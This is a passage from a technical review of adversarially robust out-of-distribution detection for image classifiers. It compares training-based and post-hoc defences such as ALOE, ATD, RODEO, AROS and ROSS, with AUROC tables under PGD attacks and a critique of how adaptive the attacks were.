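The second term penalises confident answers on altered outliers. With ten classes, $C$ is smallest, at $\log 10\approx2.30$, when every class has probability 0.1. If an attack raises one class's probability to 0.99 and the other nine share the rest equally, $C$ is 6.12, and training adjusts the weights to bring it back towards 2.30. The constant $\lambda$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much the outliers count.

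In each training step, PGD first alters a batch of images while the weights stay fixed, and gradient descent then updates the weights on the altered images. PGD only approximates the maximum loss that an allowed alteration can cause, so a low training loss does not prove robustness. Training for certificates replaces that approximation with a provable upper bound.

Chen and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of web images, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR. They compared ALOE with simpler kinds of training. The table gives the average AUROC over six OOD sets, before and after ten steps of PGD on both ID and OOD images at $\epsilon=1/255$.

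| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers, no attacks | 98.5% → 25.1% | 87.7% → 2.9% |
| Attacks on ID images, no outliers | 87.2% → 66.7% | 71.8% → 41.3% |
| Attacks on ID images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% → 78.4% | 84.6% → 53.8% |
| ALOE: attacks on ID images and outliers | 98.3% → 91.3% | 83.7% → 61.2% |

Adding unaltered outliers recovered most of the clean performance lost to adversarial training, and attacking those outliers made the detector more robust. At this budget, ALOE lowered classification accuracy slightly compared with ordinary training, from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100.

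Despite its AUROC of 91.3%, ALOE still made many errors at a practical threshold. Its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 54.0% under attack, compared with 5.5% without one. At an attack budget of 4/255, its AUROC was 75.5% and its FPR95 was 82.5%.

### Selecting informative outliers

Randomly chosen outliers are often too easy to separate from ID data. *ATOM* (2020), by the same researchers, illustrates this with clusters of ID points surrounded by outliers. Most outliers lie far from the clusters, so a detector trained on a random sample can learn a loose boundary that leaves many nearby outliers on the wrong side. ATOM therefore uses outlier mining, which picks the outliers closest to the current boundary. Training on them tightens the boundary and leaves a margin between it and the outliers. An attacker who can move a point by at most $\epsilon$ cannot push it across a boundary more than $\epsilon$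 away.

ATOM gives the classifier an extra class for outliers and uses the probability of that class as the OOD score. During training it attacks some of the selected outliers but none of the ID images. This leaves it more vulnerable to attacks on ID images, as later tests showed. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) attacked ATOM with 100 steps of PGD at $\epsilon=8/255$. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its AUROC was 98.3% without an attack, 44.7% with an attack on the OOD images, 15.6% with an attack on the ID images and 6.7% with both.

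### Earlier defences at a larger budget

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also retested defences meant to resist attacks in both directions. They trained and attacked each one at $\epsilon=8/255$, arguing that an image changed by this much still looks the same to a person. The table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD sets with CIFAR-10 as ID.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on ID | Attack on OOD | Attack on both |
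|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The OpenMax score recalibrates the logits using a statistical model of each class. The attack took 10 steps against the first four detectors and 100 against ATD, the researchers' own method, so a weaker attack does not explain ATD's lead. More steps made little difference to HAT or OSAD.

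OSAD adds denoising layers to the network and trains it to reconstruct the original image from an altered one. It was originally tested only against attacks on the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that OSAD's AUROC was 81.3% when they altered ID images to change the classifier's predicted labels, but 54.4% when they attacked the detector's score instead.

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) trains on attacked ID images and uses no outliers, yet it beat ALOE under the combined attack. This may be partly because Azizmalayeri and colleagues took ALOE's outliers from Food-101, a set of food photographs that is much narrower than the web images in the original ALOE experiments. Under the combined attack, ALOE's AUROC was about 50% on two sets of scene photographs, LSUN and iSUN, but between 19% and 23% on the other six OOD sets.

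### Adding generated outliers

ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, supplements a narrow outlier set with generated examples. It starts from a network already trained with HAT and keeps its feature extractor $\phi$. A discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a set of features comes from an ID image, and a generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into artificial features. Training maximises the following expression over $D$ and minimises it over $G$:

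$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\log\min_{\delta}D(\phi(x+\delta))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{aux}}\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}D(\phi(x+\delta))\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

The first term trains the discriminator to accept ID images after the worst change within the budget. The second trains it to reject attacked outliers, and the third to reject generated features. The generator is trained to produce features that the discriminator accepts, which should give increasingly difficult examples near the ID data. PGD does not alter these features, because the generator already optimises them to be accepted. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5.

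Most of ATD's robustness came from the feature extractor. The AUROC under the combined attack was 2.9% with an ordinary extractor. It was 51.1% with the HAT extractor but no attacks during the discriminator's training, and 69.3% with the full method. AutoAttack lowered this last figure only to 68.8%.

Robustness to attacks that cause misses can conflict with robustness to attacks that cause false alarms. In an experiment with two-dimensional points, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking in-distribution (ID) points during training moved the boundary outwards, while attacking outliers moved it inwards.

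No detector can resist both false-alarm and miss attacks when an ID image and an outlier differ by at most $2\epsilon$ in every pixel value. The image halfway between them is within $\epsilon$ of both, so an attacker can reach it from either one. If the detector flags the halfway image, an attacker can cause a false alarm by starting from the ID image, and if it accepts the halfway image, an attacker can cause a miss by starting from the outlier. At $\epsilon=8/255$, the two original images would have to differ by no more than 16/255 in every pixel value. Photographs of different things are almost never that similar, so the failures in these experiments probably come from what the networks learned rather than from this limit.

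### Why the choice of outliers matters

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari et al., 2024) argues that auxiliary outliers should be diverse and close to the in-distribution data, but still clearly different from it in meaning. It supports the conditions of diversity and closeness with a simple model.

Suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and test outliers follow the same distribution shifted to mean 4. The detector trains on auxiliary outliers with mean $a'$. The best boundary between the two training groups lies halfway, at $a'/2$. An attacker can move any test input by 0.5.

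| Mean of the auxiliary outliers | Boundary | False alarms under attack | Misses under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% |

Training on distant outliers leaves too much space on the ID side of the boundary, which an attacker can exploit. But this model only partly explains why distant outliers hurt real detectors. In the model, they move the boundary without changing how the inputs are ranked, so the AUROC would stay the same and a developer could repair the detector by resetting its threshold on ID data. In a neural network, the outliers also affect which features the network learns, and a new threshold cannot correct those.

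The argument for diversity is stronger. If all the auxiliary outliers lie to the right of the ID data, the best boundary is a straight line (a plane in higher dimensions) on the right, and the detector accepts every outlier on the left. Resetting the threshold does not help because those outliers score as more familiar than the ID inputs. If the auxiliary outliers surround the ID data, the best boundary is a sphere, which catches outliers from any direction at that distance.

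RODEO creates such outliers from the ID images themselves. A language tool finds words close in meaning to each ID label, such as "nail" for "screw", and the method adds negative descriptions such as "broken screw". A diffusion model then removes noise step by step from a partly noised ID image, while CLIP steers the result towards one of these words or descriptions. The amount of starting noise varies, so some outliers stay closer to the original than others. A filter removes images that still match the ID label too well. Finally, RODEO uses adversarial training to make a classifier put the remaining images in an extra class.

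Mirzaei and colleagues tested RODEO on one-class detection, where one of CIFAR-10's ten classes is ID and the other nine are OOD. Averaged over the ten choices of ID class, the AUROC was 87.4% without an attack. When both ID and OOD images were attacked at $\epsilon=8/255$, it fell to 70.2% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 69.3% under AutoAttack.

They then changed only the source of the outliers. The table gives one-class AUROC before and after 1,000 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and 2/255 for the larger CT images.

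| Source of outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | Head CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% → 15.2% | 60.1% → 11.6% | 59.0% → 0.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% → 69.3% | 90.0% → 42.8% | 61.8% → 1.3% |
| ImageNet blended with ID images | 59.4% → 30.8% | 59.6% → 1.7% | 54.4% → 20.6% |
| RODEO | 87.4% → 70.2% | 99.4% → 94.6% | 87.3% → 68.6% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as the generated outliers. The generator helped far more with digits and CT scans, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Generating outliers may therefore add little when a detector is built for ordinary photographs, but it could greatly improve a medical detector.

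Closeness and diversity aren't enough on their own. Mirzaei and colleagues combined the two in a single measure. For CIFAR-10, blended images scored slightly higher on it than plain ImageNet images (3.34 against 3.21) but produced a much weaker detector, perhaps because a blended image still contains part of an ID image, which makes the "outlier" label misleading.

RODEO's advantage also depends on the task. In a separate test with all of CIFAR-10 as ID and several OOD sets, its AUROC under 1,000 steps of PGD was 69.5%, compared with 69.1% for ATD. With CIFAR-100 as ID, RODEO led by more, 64.7% to 54.8%.

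### Balancing clean and robust performance

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and detectors built on less accurate classifiers tend to detect outliers less well. HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, separates the goals so that a developer can weight each one. With $p(x)$ for the network's class probabilities and $U$ for the uniform distribution, its losses on an ID image and on an auxiliary outlier are

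$$\ell_{\mathrm{ID}}=-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),p(x+\delta)\big)-\gamma\log p_{\tilde y}(x+2\delta)$$

$$\ell_{\mathrm{aux}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),U\big)+\beta\max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),p(x+\delta)\big)$$

and the total is the average of $\ell_{\mathrm{ID}}$ plus $\eta$ times the average of $\ell_{\mathrm{aux}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

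The first term of each loss trains the network to label an unaltered ID image correctly, or to spread its probabilities evenly for an unaltered outlier. The terms with $\beta$ keep the network's output stable under attack. ALOE trains only on attacked images, so it has no separate term for unaltered ones.

The last term of $\ell_{\mathrm{ID}}$ comes from HAT. Adversarial training can push decision boundaries farther from the ID images than the budget requires, which harms clean accuracy. HALO therefore doubles each perturbation and trains the network to give the resulting image, $x+2\delta$, the label $\tilde y$ that an undefended network gives to $x+\delta$. This makes the network less likely to keep the original label well beyond the budget.

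Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO and six other methods on CIFAR-10, using the same outlier set for every method that uses outliers. They attacked all seven with 40 steps of PGD at $\epsilon=8/255$. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. TRADES is adversarial training on ID images alone, with the same kind of stability term as HALO.

| Method | No attack | Attack on ID | Attack on OOD | Attack on both |
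|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 91.4% | 3.3% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| TRADES | 71.7% | 57.3% | 58.6% | 44.5% |
| ALOE | 73.8% | 50.8% | 53.7% | 31.9% |
| OSAD | 74.5% | 51.8% | 54.9% | 33.2% |
| ATD | 80.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 35.0% |
| HALO | 83.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 48.9% |

Every method with some robustness in both directions lost clean performance. HALO lost the least, about 7 points compared with outlier exposure, while ALOE lost almost 17. The TRADES results again show that training on attacked outliers doesn't automatically help, since TRADES used none and still beat ALOE under all three attacks.

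When ID and OOD images are both attacked, HALO's AUROC of 48.9% is about as good as guessing. HALO is more useful against an attacker who controls only one kind of input, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues also consider the more realistic case. Averaged over all six OOD sets, its AUROC was 91.1% without an attack, 77.8% under an attack on ID images and 79.6% under an attack on OOD images.

The best weights depend on the expected attack. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 improved HALO's AUROC against attacks on both sides but worsened it against attacks on one side, probably because the clean AUROC was lower to begin with. Raising $\eta$ improved detection in every setting but slightly lowered classification accuracy. *BootOOD* (2025), which proposes a detector for unaltered inputs, notes that even without attacks, a classifier's accuracy can fall when it also has to accommodate many kinds of outliers.

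Adversarial training reduces detection performance more on harder datasets. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes than either CIFAR set, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ALOE with softmax confidence at a budget of 4/255. Its AUROC was 57.5% without an attack and 0.5% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked. ATD reached 88.3% without an attack and 63.5% under a stronger attack than ALOE faced. They also point out that even robust classification remains difficult on TinyImageNet, where adversarially trained classifiers labelled fewer than 20% of attacked images correctly at 8/255.

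### Stable embeddings

Two later methods don't use auxiliary outlier images. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) proposes AROS, which is designed to cancel a perturbation inside the network. AROS first trains a classifier adversarially on ID images and keeps its feature extractor. It then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and samples unlikely points from it as artificial outliers.

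The features next pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer whose state $z$ changes continuously over time according to a learned function $h$:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z),\qquad z(0)=\phi(x)$$

An equilibrium is a point $z^*$ where $h(z^*)=0$, so a state that starts there stays there. A small deviation $u=z-z^*$ follows $du/dt\approx Au$, where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ at $z^*$. If every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part, the deviation shrinks to zero. In one dimension with $A=-2$, for example, $e^{-2}$ (about 14%) of the deviation remains after one unit of time.

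AROS avoids computing eigenvalues by using a sufficient condition: each diagonal entry of $A$ is negative, and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The training loss favors matrices of this form and keeps the training features near equilibria. A final layer with orthogonal weights separates the equilibria for ID data from those for outliers, and the probability this layer assigns to the outlier class is the OOD score.

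These stability theorems do not amount to a certificate. They apply only within an unspecified distance of an equilibrium, and the loss favours their conditions but does not guarantee them on new inputs. The theorems also do not limit how far a change of 8/255 per pixel can move the features that enter the stabilising layer.

The empirical results are the strongest of any method tested against the same attacks. The table gives the AUROC at $\epsilon=8/255$ with attacks on both ID and OOD images.

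| ID and OOD sets | Attack | ALOE | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | None | 78.8% | 82.0% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | PGD, 1,000 steps | 16.1% | 37.1% | 37.8% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 14.8% | 36.2% | 35.9% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | None | 43.6% | 57.5% | 61.5% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 1,000 steps | 1.3% | 12.1% | 29.0% | 67.0% |
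| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0.0% | 10.5% | 28.3% | 66.5% |

AROS also did well with ImageNet as ID and the Textures dataset as OOD. An attack using 1,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255 reduced its AUROC from 78.3% to 69.2%, while the same attack reduced ATD's AUROC to 15.7%.

Almost all of this robustness depends on the stability terms. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced the full loss with ordinary cross-entropy, the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell from 80.1% to 17.6%.

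Such a large effect from one layer needs careful testing. The contraction that shrinks a perturbation also shrinks the gradient that an attacker follows. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it tolerates some shrinkage, but rounding errors can corrupt the signs of extremely small gradients. AutoAttack includes a component that uses no gradients, which makes it less likely that corrupted gradients explain the effect, but does not rule it out. An adaptive attack that targets the features before the stabilising layer would give better evidence.

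### Sharpness-aware geometric defence

Adversarial training can leave the network at a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) presents SaGD, a method meant to avoid this. For each update, SaGD finds nearby weights with a higher loss and uses the gradient there, which steers training towards flatter regions.

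SaGD represents images in two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space. On the sphere, training gathers each class into a compact cluster. The hyperbolic space suits hierarchies of categories. The OOD score is the distance from an image's representation to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images. Training uses ID images perturbed by Jitter, an attack on the class label that adds random noise to its objective.

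With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and six OOD datasets, SaGD's average AUROC was 95.8% without an attack. At $\epsilon=8/255$, it fell to 94.7% under ten steps of PGD and 93.0% under AutoAttack. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, PGD appeared to raise the average AUROC from 87.3% to 88.1%.

That improvement suggests the attacks did not target the OOD score. An attack that finds the worst case for the score never helps the detector, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The attacks came from a standard toolbox for attacking classifiers, while SaGD's score is a distance between representations. In the same experiment, an undefended Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 73.6%, whereas Chen and colleagues had reduced such a detector to 1.1% at half the budget by attacking its score directly. SaGD's figures therefore cannot show whether it is more robust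 than HALO or AROS.

In this weaker test, the Jitter training produced most of the benefit. The average AUROC over the clean test and five attacks was 80.4% without it, 94.5% with it but without the sharpness-aware updates, and 94.8% with both. The sharpness-aware updates had a larger effect on FPR95, which they lowered from 32.4% to 27.7%.

### Outliers unlike those used in training

A deployed detector will encounter outliers its developers did not anticipate, and averages over several OOD sets can hide large differences between them. ATD averaged 69.3% under the combined attack, scoring 93.7% on flowers and 90.2% on MNIST digits but only 47.0% on TinyImageNet. It scored 38.0% on CIFAR-100, which was not part of the average. In the experiments of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, ATD reached 95.5% on MNIST and no more than 46.0% on any other set. They suspect that its discriminator overfitted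 to this simple kind of image.

Mirzaei and Mathis tested the four methods below on several OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) data. The figures are AUROC when a 1,000-step PGD attack perturbs both ID and OOD images by up to 8/255.

| OOD set | ALOE | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 37.1% | 37.8% | 80.1% |
| SVHN house numbers | 26.6% | 39.0% | 38.2% | 86.4% |
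| Places365 scenes | 21.9% | 59.8% | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| LSUN scenes | 50.7% | 68.1% | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| iSUN scenes | 49.5% | 65.9% | 78.7% | 81.2% |

The three methods that train on outlier images protected far better against some outliers than others. RODEO beat AROS on LSUN but fell below chance on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. CIFAR-100 is difficult because it resembles CIFAR-10, the ID data. SVHN's house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, so the poor results on SVHN are more likely due to the training outliers containing little that was similar to house numbers.

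AROS varied much less, which fits its use of artificial features around the whole ID distribution instead of a particular set of images. For methods that rely on outlier images, a developer should test OOD sets that resemble neither the ID data nor the training outliers, and report the worst result alongside the average.

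## Hardening a finished model, and testing whether a defence holds

Adversarial training requires access to the network's weights, suitable training data and a lot of computing time. A developer who relies on a finished network, or uses one only through an online service, may lack all three. Post-hoc defences leave the weights unchanged and alter how the detector scores an input, usually by also scoring slightly changed copies of it. They are easy to install, but researchers have often tested them with attacks that were not designed to get around the defence, so the published results need careful reading.

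### Moving the input before scoring it

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, designed ODIN to improve detection on unaltered images, not to resist attacks. Its first change, dividing the logits by a temperature $T$, gives the class probabilities

$$p_k(x;T)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

Ordinary confidence saturates, so it hardly separates the logits $(10,0,0)$ and $(20,0,0)$, which both give a confidence above 0.999. When the temperature $T$ is large, the top probability is approximately $\frac1K+\frac{f_{\max}-\bar f}{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of classes, $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar f$ is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the largest logit exceeds the average, and that gap is twice as large for the second input.

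Its second change, the nudge towards higher confidence, is a single step of size $\eta$:

$$\tilde x=x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log\max_k p_k(x;T)\big)$$

This step tends to raise the confidence of ID images more than that of outliers. With $T=1000$ and $\eta=0.0012$, ODIN lowered the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet images. However, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\eta$ separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of tuning images mattered little.

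ODIN did worse in a later comparison on a different network. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an average AUROC of 86.3% for ODIN over six OOD sets, compared with 89.8% for plain softmax confidence. They attribute this to outliers that resemble ID data, because ODIN's step raises the network's confidence on these outliers, while its confidence on ID images is already too high to rise much.

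Their own method, PRO, moves the input the other way. It starts from $x_0=x$, takes $K$ steps that raise the OOD score and keeps the highest score along the path:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x_t)\big),\qquad S_{\mathrm{PRO}}(x)=\max_{0\le t\le K}S(x_t)$$

PRO relies on the observation that a small change to an image lowers the network's confidence more for outliers than for ID images. It worked best with GEN, a score that generalises the entropy of the class probabilities. On the same CIFAR-10 tests, PRO raised GEN's AUROC from 90.3% to 91.8% and lowered its FPR95 from 41.0% to 29.6%.

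PRO helped more on a network already trained for robustness, where AUROC rose from 92.1% to 95.0% and FPR95 fell from 42.9% to 19.8%. Chen, Yeh and colleagues partly explain this larger gain. If the average worst-case loss on ID images is below $L$, the average worst-case confidence is above $e^{-L}$, which is 0.61 for $L=0.5$. Training gives no such lower bound for outliers, so PRO can reduce their confidence further.

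ODIN's step moves the input in the same direction as a miss attack, while PRO's steps move it in the same direction as a false-alarm attack. Stoica and colleagues found that each method gives some protection against the attack it resembles but can make the detector more vulnerable to the opposite one. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset and a budget of 4/255. The fDBD score measures how close an input's features are to the class boundaries.

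| Detector | False-alarm attack on ID | Miss attack on OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| ODIN | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| fDBD | 32.9% | 30.4% |
| fDBD with PRO | 38.8% | 28.4% |

The text of their paper and its results table give ODIN's two figures in opposite orders. This report uses the table's order because only that order fits their explanation.

The likely reason for this pattern is that PRO can lower a score only slightly once an attack has pushed it far in either direction. Suppose a false-alarm attack has lowered an ID image's confidence to 0.3, while an unaltered outlier has a confidence of 0.5. PRO might lower the ID image only to 0.25, because the attack has already lowered it most of the way, and the outlier to 0.2, which restores the correct order. A miss attack might raise the outlier's confidence to 0.999, where small steps barely change the softmax.

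PRO would resist miss attacks better if its search were perfect. If it could find the highest score anywhere within $\epsilon$ of an altered outlier, that score would be at least as high as the original outlier's, because the original image lies within that distance. But PRO searches in small gradient steps, which may not lead back to the original image.

### Comparing an input with reference images

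ODIN and PRO need gradients, which an online service rarely provides. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) proposes MixDiff, which needs only the model's outputs. In one example, a classifier confidently labels a picture of a train "bus". Blending in a picture of a camel sharply weakens the evidence for "bus", but the same blend affects a picture of a real bus much less.

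MixDiff first obtains the predicted class of the input $x$ and takes a known ID image $r$ of that class. It then blends both with the same auxiliary image $u_i$ and compares their scores:

$$\mathrm{MixDiff}(x)=\underset{i,\,\lambda}{\mathrm{average}}\Big[S\big(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)u_i\big)-S\big(\lambda r+(1-\lambda)u_i\big)\Big]$$

The mixing ratio $\lambda$ takes several values between 0 and 1. With several reference images, MixDiff averages the model's outputs for them before computing the second score. The detector adds a multiple of the result to the original score. The main experiments used 14 auxiliary images and seven ratios, so each input needed 98 extra model evaluations, although two extra evaluations were enough for a small improvement.

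Lee, Byun and colleagues tested MixDiff on CLIP, with six CIFAR-10 classes as ID and the other four as OOD. The table gives AUROC under PGD with a budget of only 1/255.

| Score | No attack | Attack on ID | Attack on OOD | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 89.9% | 47.4% | 13.8% | 2.7% |
| Entropy with MixDiff | 90.6% | 54.7% | 31.8% | 8.8% |
| MixDiff alone | 88.2% | 61.0% | 40.3% | 20.5% |

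The entropy row adds to Fort's evidence that detectors built on CLIP are easy to fool. MixDiff helps in every column, but the detector still ranks attacked outliers as more familiar than ID images. These figures probably overstate MixDiff's robustness, because the attack targeted CLIP's output for the single image and ignored the blending. Blending is a weighted average, so an attacker who knows about it can include it when computing gradients.

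### How ROSS scores noisy copies

ROSS, the method of Stoica and colleagues, replaces directed steps with random noise. It works with any base score $S$ and proceeds as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise $\xi_i$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each copy. The standard settings are $N=25$ and $\sigma=0.1$.
2. Compute the base score $S(x+\xi_i)$ of every copy.
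3. Take the median $m$ of these scores.
4. Compute the median absolute deviation $d$, which is the median of the distances $|S(x+\xi_i)-m|$. A small $d$ means that the score is stable under noise.
5. Compare $m$ with a cutoff $c$, the 95th percentile of the medians of held-out ID images. If $m$ is below $c$, subtract a bonus for stability.

With the sign used here, the final score is

$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}}(x)=\begin{cases}m & \text{if } m\ge c\\[2pt] m-\dfrac{\lambda}{d}\,(c-m) & \text{if } m<c\end{cases}$$

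where $\lambda$, here the weight of the bonus, is normally 0.05.

The median makes attacks harder because a few unusually low scores cannot move it far. To lower the median below a threshold, the attacker has to lower the scores of about half the noisy copies below that threshold. A median over random noise also has a provable bound, which the next section derives.

The following example uses five copies, softmax confidence as the base score and a cutoff of $-0.60$.

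| Image | Scores of the noisy copies | Median | Deviation $d$ | Bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | −0.93, −0.92, −0.90, −0.89, −0.88 | −0.90 | 0.02 | 0.75 | −1.65 |
| OOD | −1.00, −0.99, −0.90, −0.80, −0.75 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −1.05 |

The medians are equal, but the outlier's scores vary more, so it receives a smaller bonus and ranks as stranger. The cutoff prevents the bonus from going to inputs with consistently strange scores. Some outliers look nothing like the training data but have very stable scores, and a bonus would make them appear familiar.

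With the threshold set at $c$, which keeps about 95% of ID inputs, ROSS makes the same decisions as the median alone. The bonus applies only to medians below $c$ and lowers them further, so it never moves an input across $c$. In the example, the detector accepts both images at a threshold of $-0.60$, with or without the bonus. The bonus can still change AUROC and decisions at stricter thresholds.

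Stoica and colleagues nevertheless report an FPR95 of 45.8% for ROSS and 53.8% for the median alone on CIFAR-10, with GEN as the base score. Apart from random variation in the noise, these values can differ under the formula only if the cutoff accepted more than 95% of the test ID images. In their main comparison on CIFAR-100, the two values were almost identical.

Whether outliers have less stable scores also depends on the dataset. Ranking images by instability alone gave an AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10, but 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, so on those two datasets outliers were usually *more* stable than ID images. ROSS's clean AUROC on both was practically the same as the median's. Most of its robustness there probably comes from the median too, but Stoica and colleagues give no results for the median alone under attack.

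### ROSS under attack

Stoica and colleagues attacked each detector with 40 steps of PGD, following the gradient of the base score. The table shows average AUROC over six out-of-distribution datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset.

| Detector | False-alarm attack, 4/255 | Miss attack, 4/255 | False-alarm attack, 8/255 | Miss attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.7% | 25.1% | 27.9% | 3.8% |
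| ODIN | 50.4% | 25.9% | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| fDBD | 58.9% | 43.5% | 35.5% | 17.9% |
| fDBD with PRO | 72.4% | 47.6% | 54.1% | 19.6% |
| Softmax confidence with ROSS | 69.7% | 70.0% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 74.3% | 74.6% | 59.1% | 58.8% |

ROSS gives similar protection in both directions, and it is far better than PRO against miss attacks. For softmax confidence at 8/255, it raises the AUROC from 3.8% to 52.7%, which is still close to chance. At a threshold that keeps 95% of unaltered ID images, the detector accepts 89.8% of the attacked outliers. With fDBD, the best base score in this test, it accepts 82.0%.

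The results on CIFAR-100 are weaker. At 8/255, every version of ROSS had an AUROC below 45% in both directions. At the smallest budget, 2/255, PRO can do better than ROSS against false alarms. On CIFAR-10, fDBD had an AUROC of 82.7% with PRO and 81.0% with ROSS.

Noise also makes the detector worse on unaltered images. The next table uses GEN as the base score on CIFAR-10 and varies only the amount of noise.

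| Noise $\sigma$ | AUROC, no attack | FPR95, no attack | AUROC, false-alarm attack, 8/255 | AUROC, miss attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 32.2% | 44.8% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 36.1% | 54.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 45.8% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 82.1% | 55.8% | 50.5% |

Noise at $\sigma=0.1$ lowers clean AUROC by about 5.6 points from the 90.3% that GEN reached without noise in tests by Chen, Yeh and colleagues on the same benchmark, though Stoica and colleagues call the loss minimal. At $\sigma=0.25$ the attack does little further damage because the noise has already ruined the detector. The smallest amount of noise gives excellent clean results but little protection against a strong miss attack.

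A graphics card can process the 25 copies together, so the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. Using five copies instead of 25 changed the AUROC under attack by less than one point.

### Did the attack really test ROSS?

The main attack looks for an image $x+\delta$ with a low base score, but ROSS uses the median score over noisy copies of that image. The attack may find only a narrow dip in the score, in which case most of the copies land outside the dip and keep ordinary scores. An attacker who knows about ROSS would search for a broad region of low scores.

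The standard way to do this is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over fresh noise at every step:

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x S(x+\delta+\xi_i)$$

The average points in a direction that lowers the score for the noisy copies as a group. With only a few copies, the average can be very inaccurate, and PGD then follows a partly random sign.

Stoica and colleagues anticipate this objection. They cite earlier work on randomised defences to argue that averaging helps the attacker only when the noise is much stronger, at about $\sigma=0.5$. They also ran an averaging attack against ROSS on CIFAR-10, with $N=5$ and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the ordinary attack on the base score, with AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower.

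This result shows only that one adaptive attack did no better than a simple one at a moderate budget, not that ROSS withstands adaptive attacks in general. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the simple attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well. When it does worse, the search probably went badly, perhaps because five noisy copies gave a poor estimate of the gradient. The authors do not state the attack's direction or give its full results.

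A stronger test would start from the image the simple attack found and then try to lower the median itself. It would increase the number of noisy copies per step until the attack stopped improving, and it would cover both directions at 8/255. Until someone runs it, the published AUROC values are upper limits on ROSS's worst-case AUROC.

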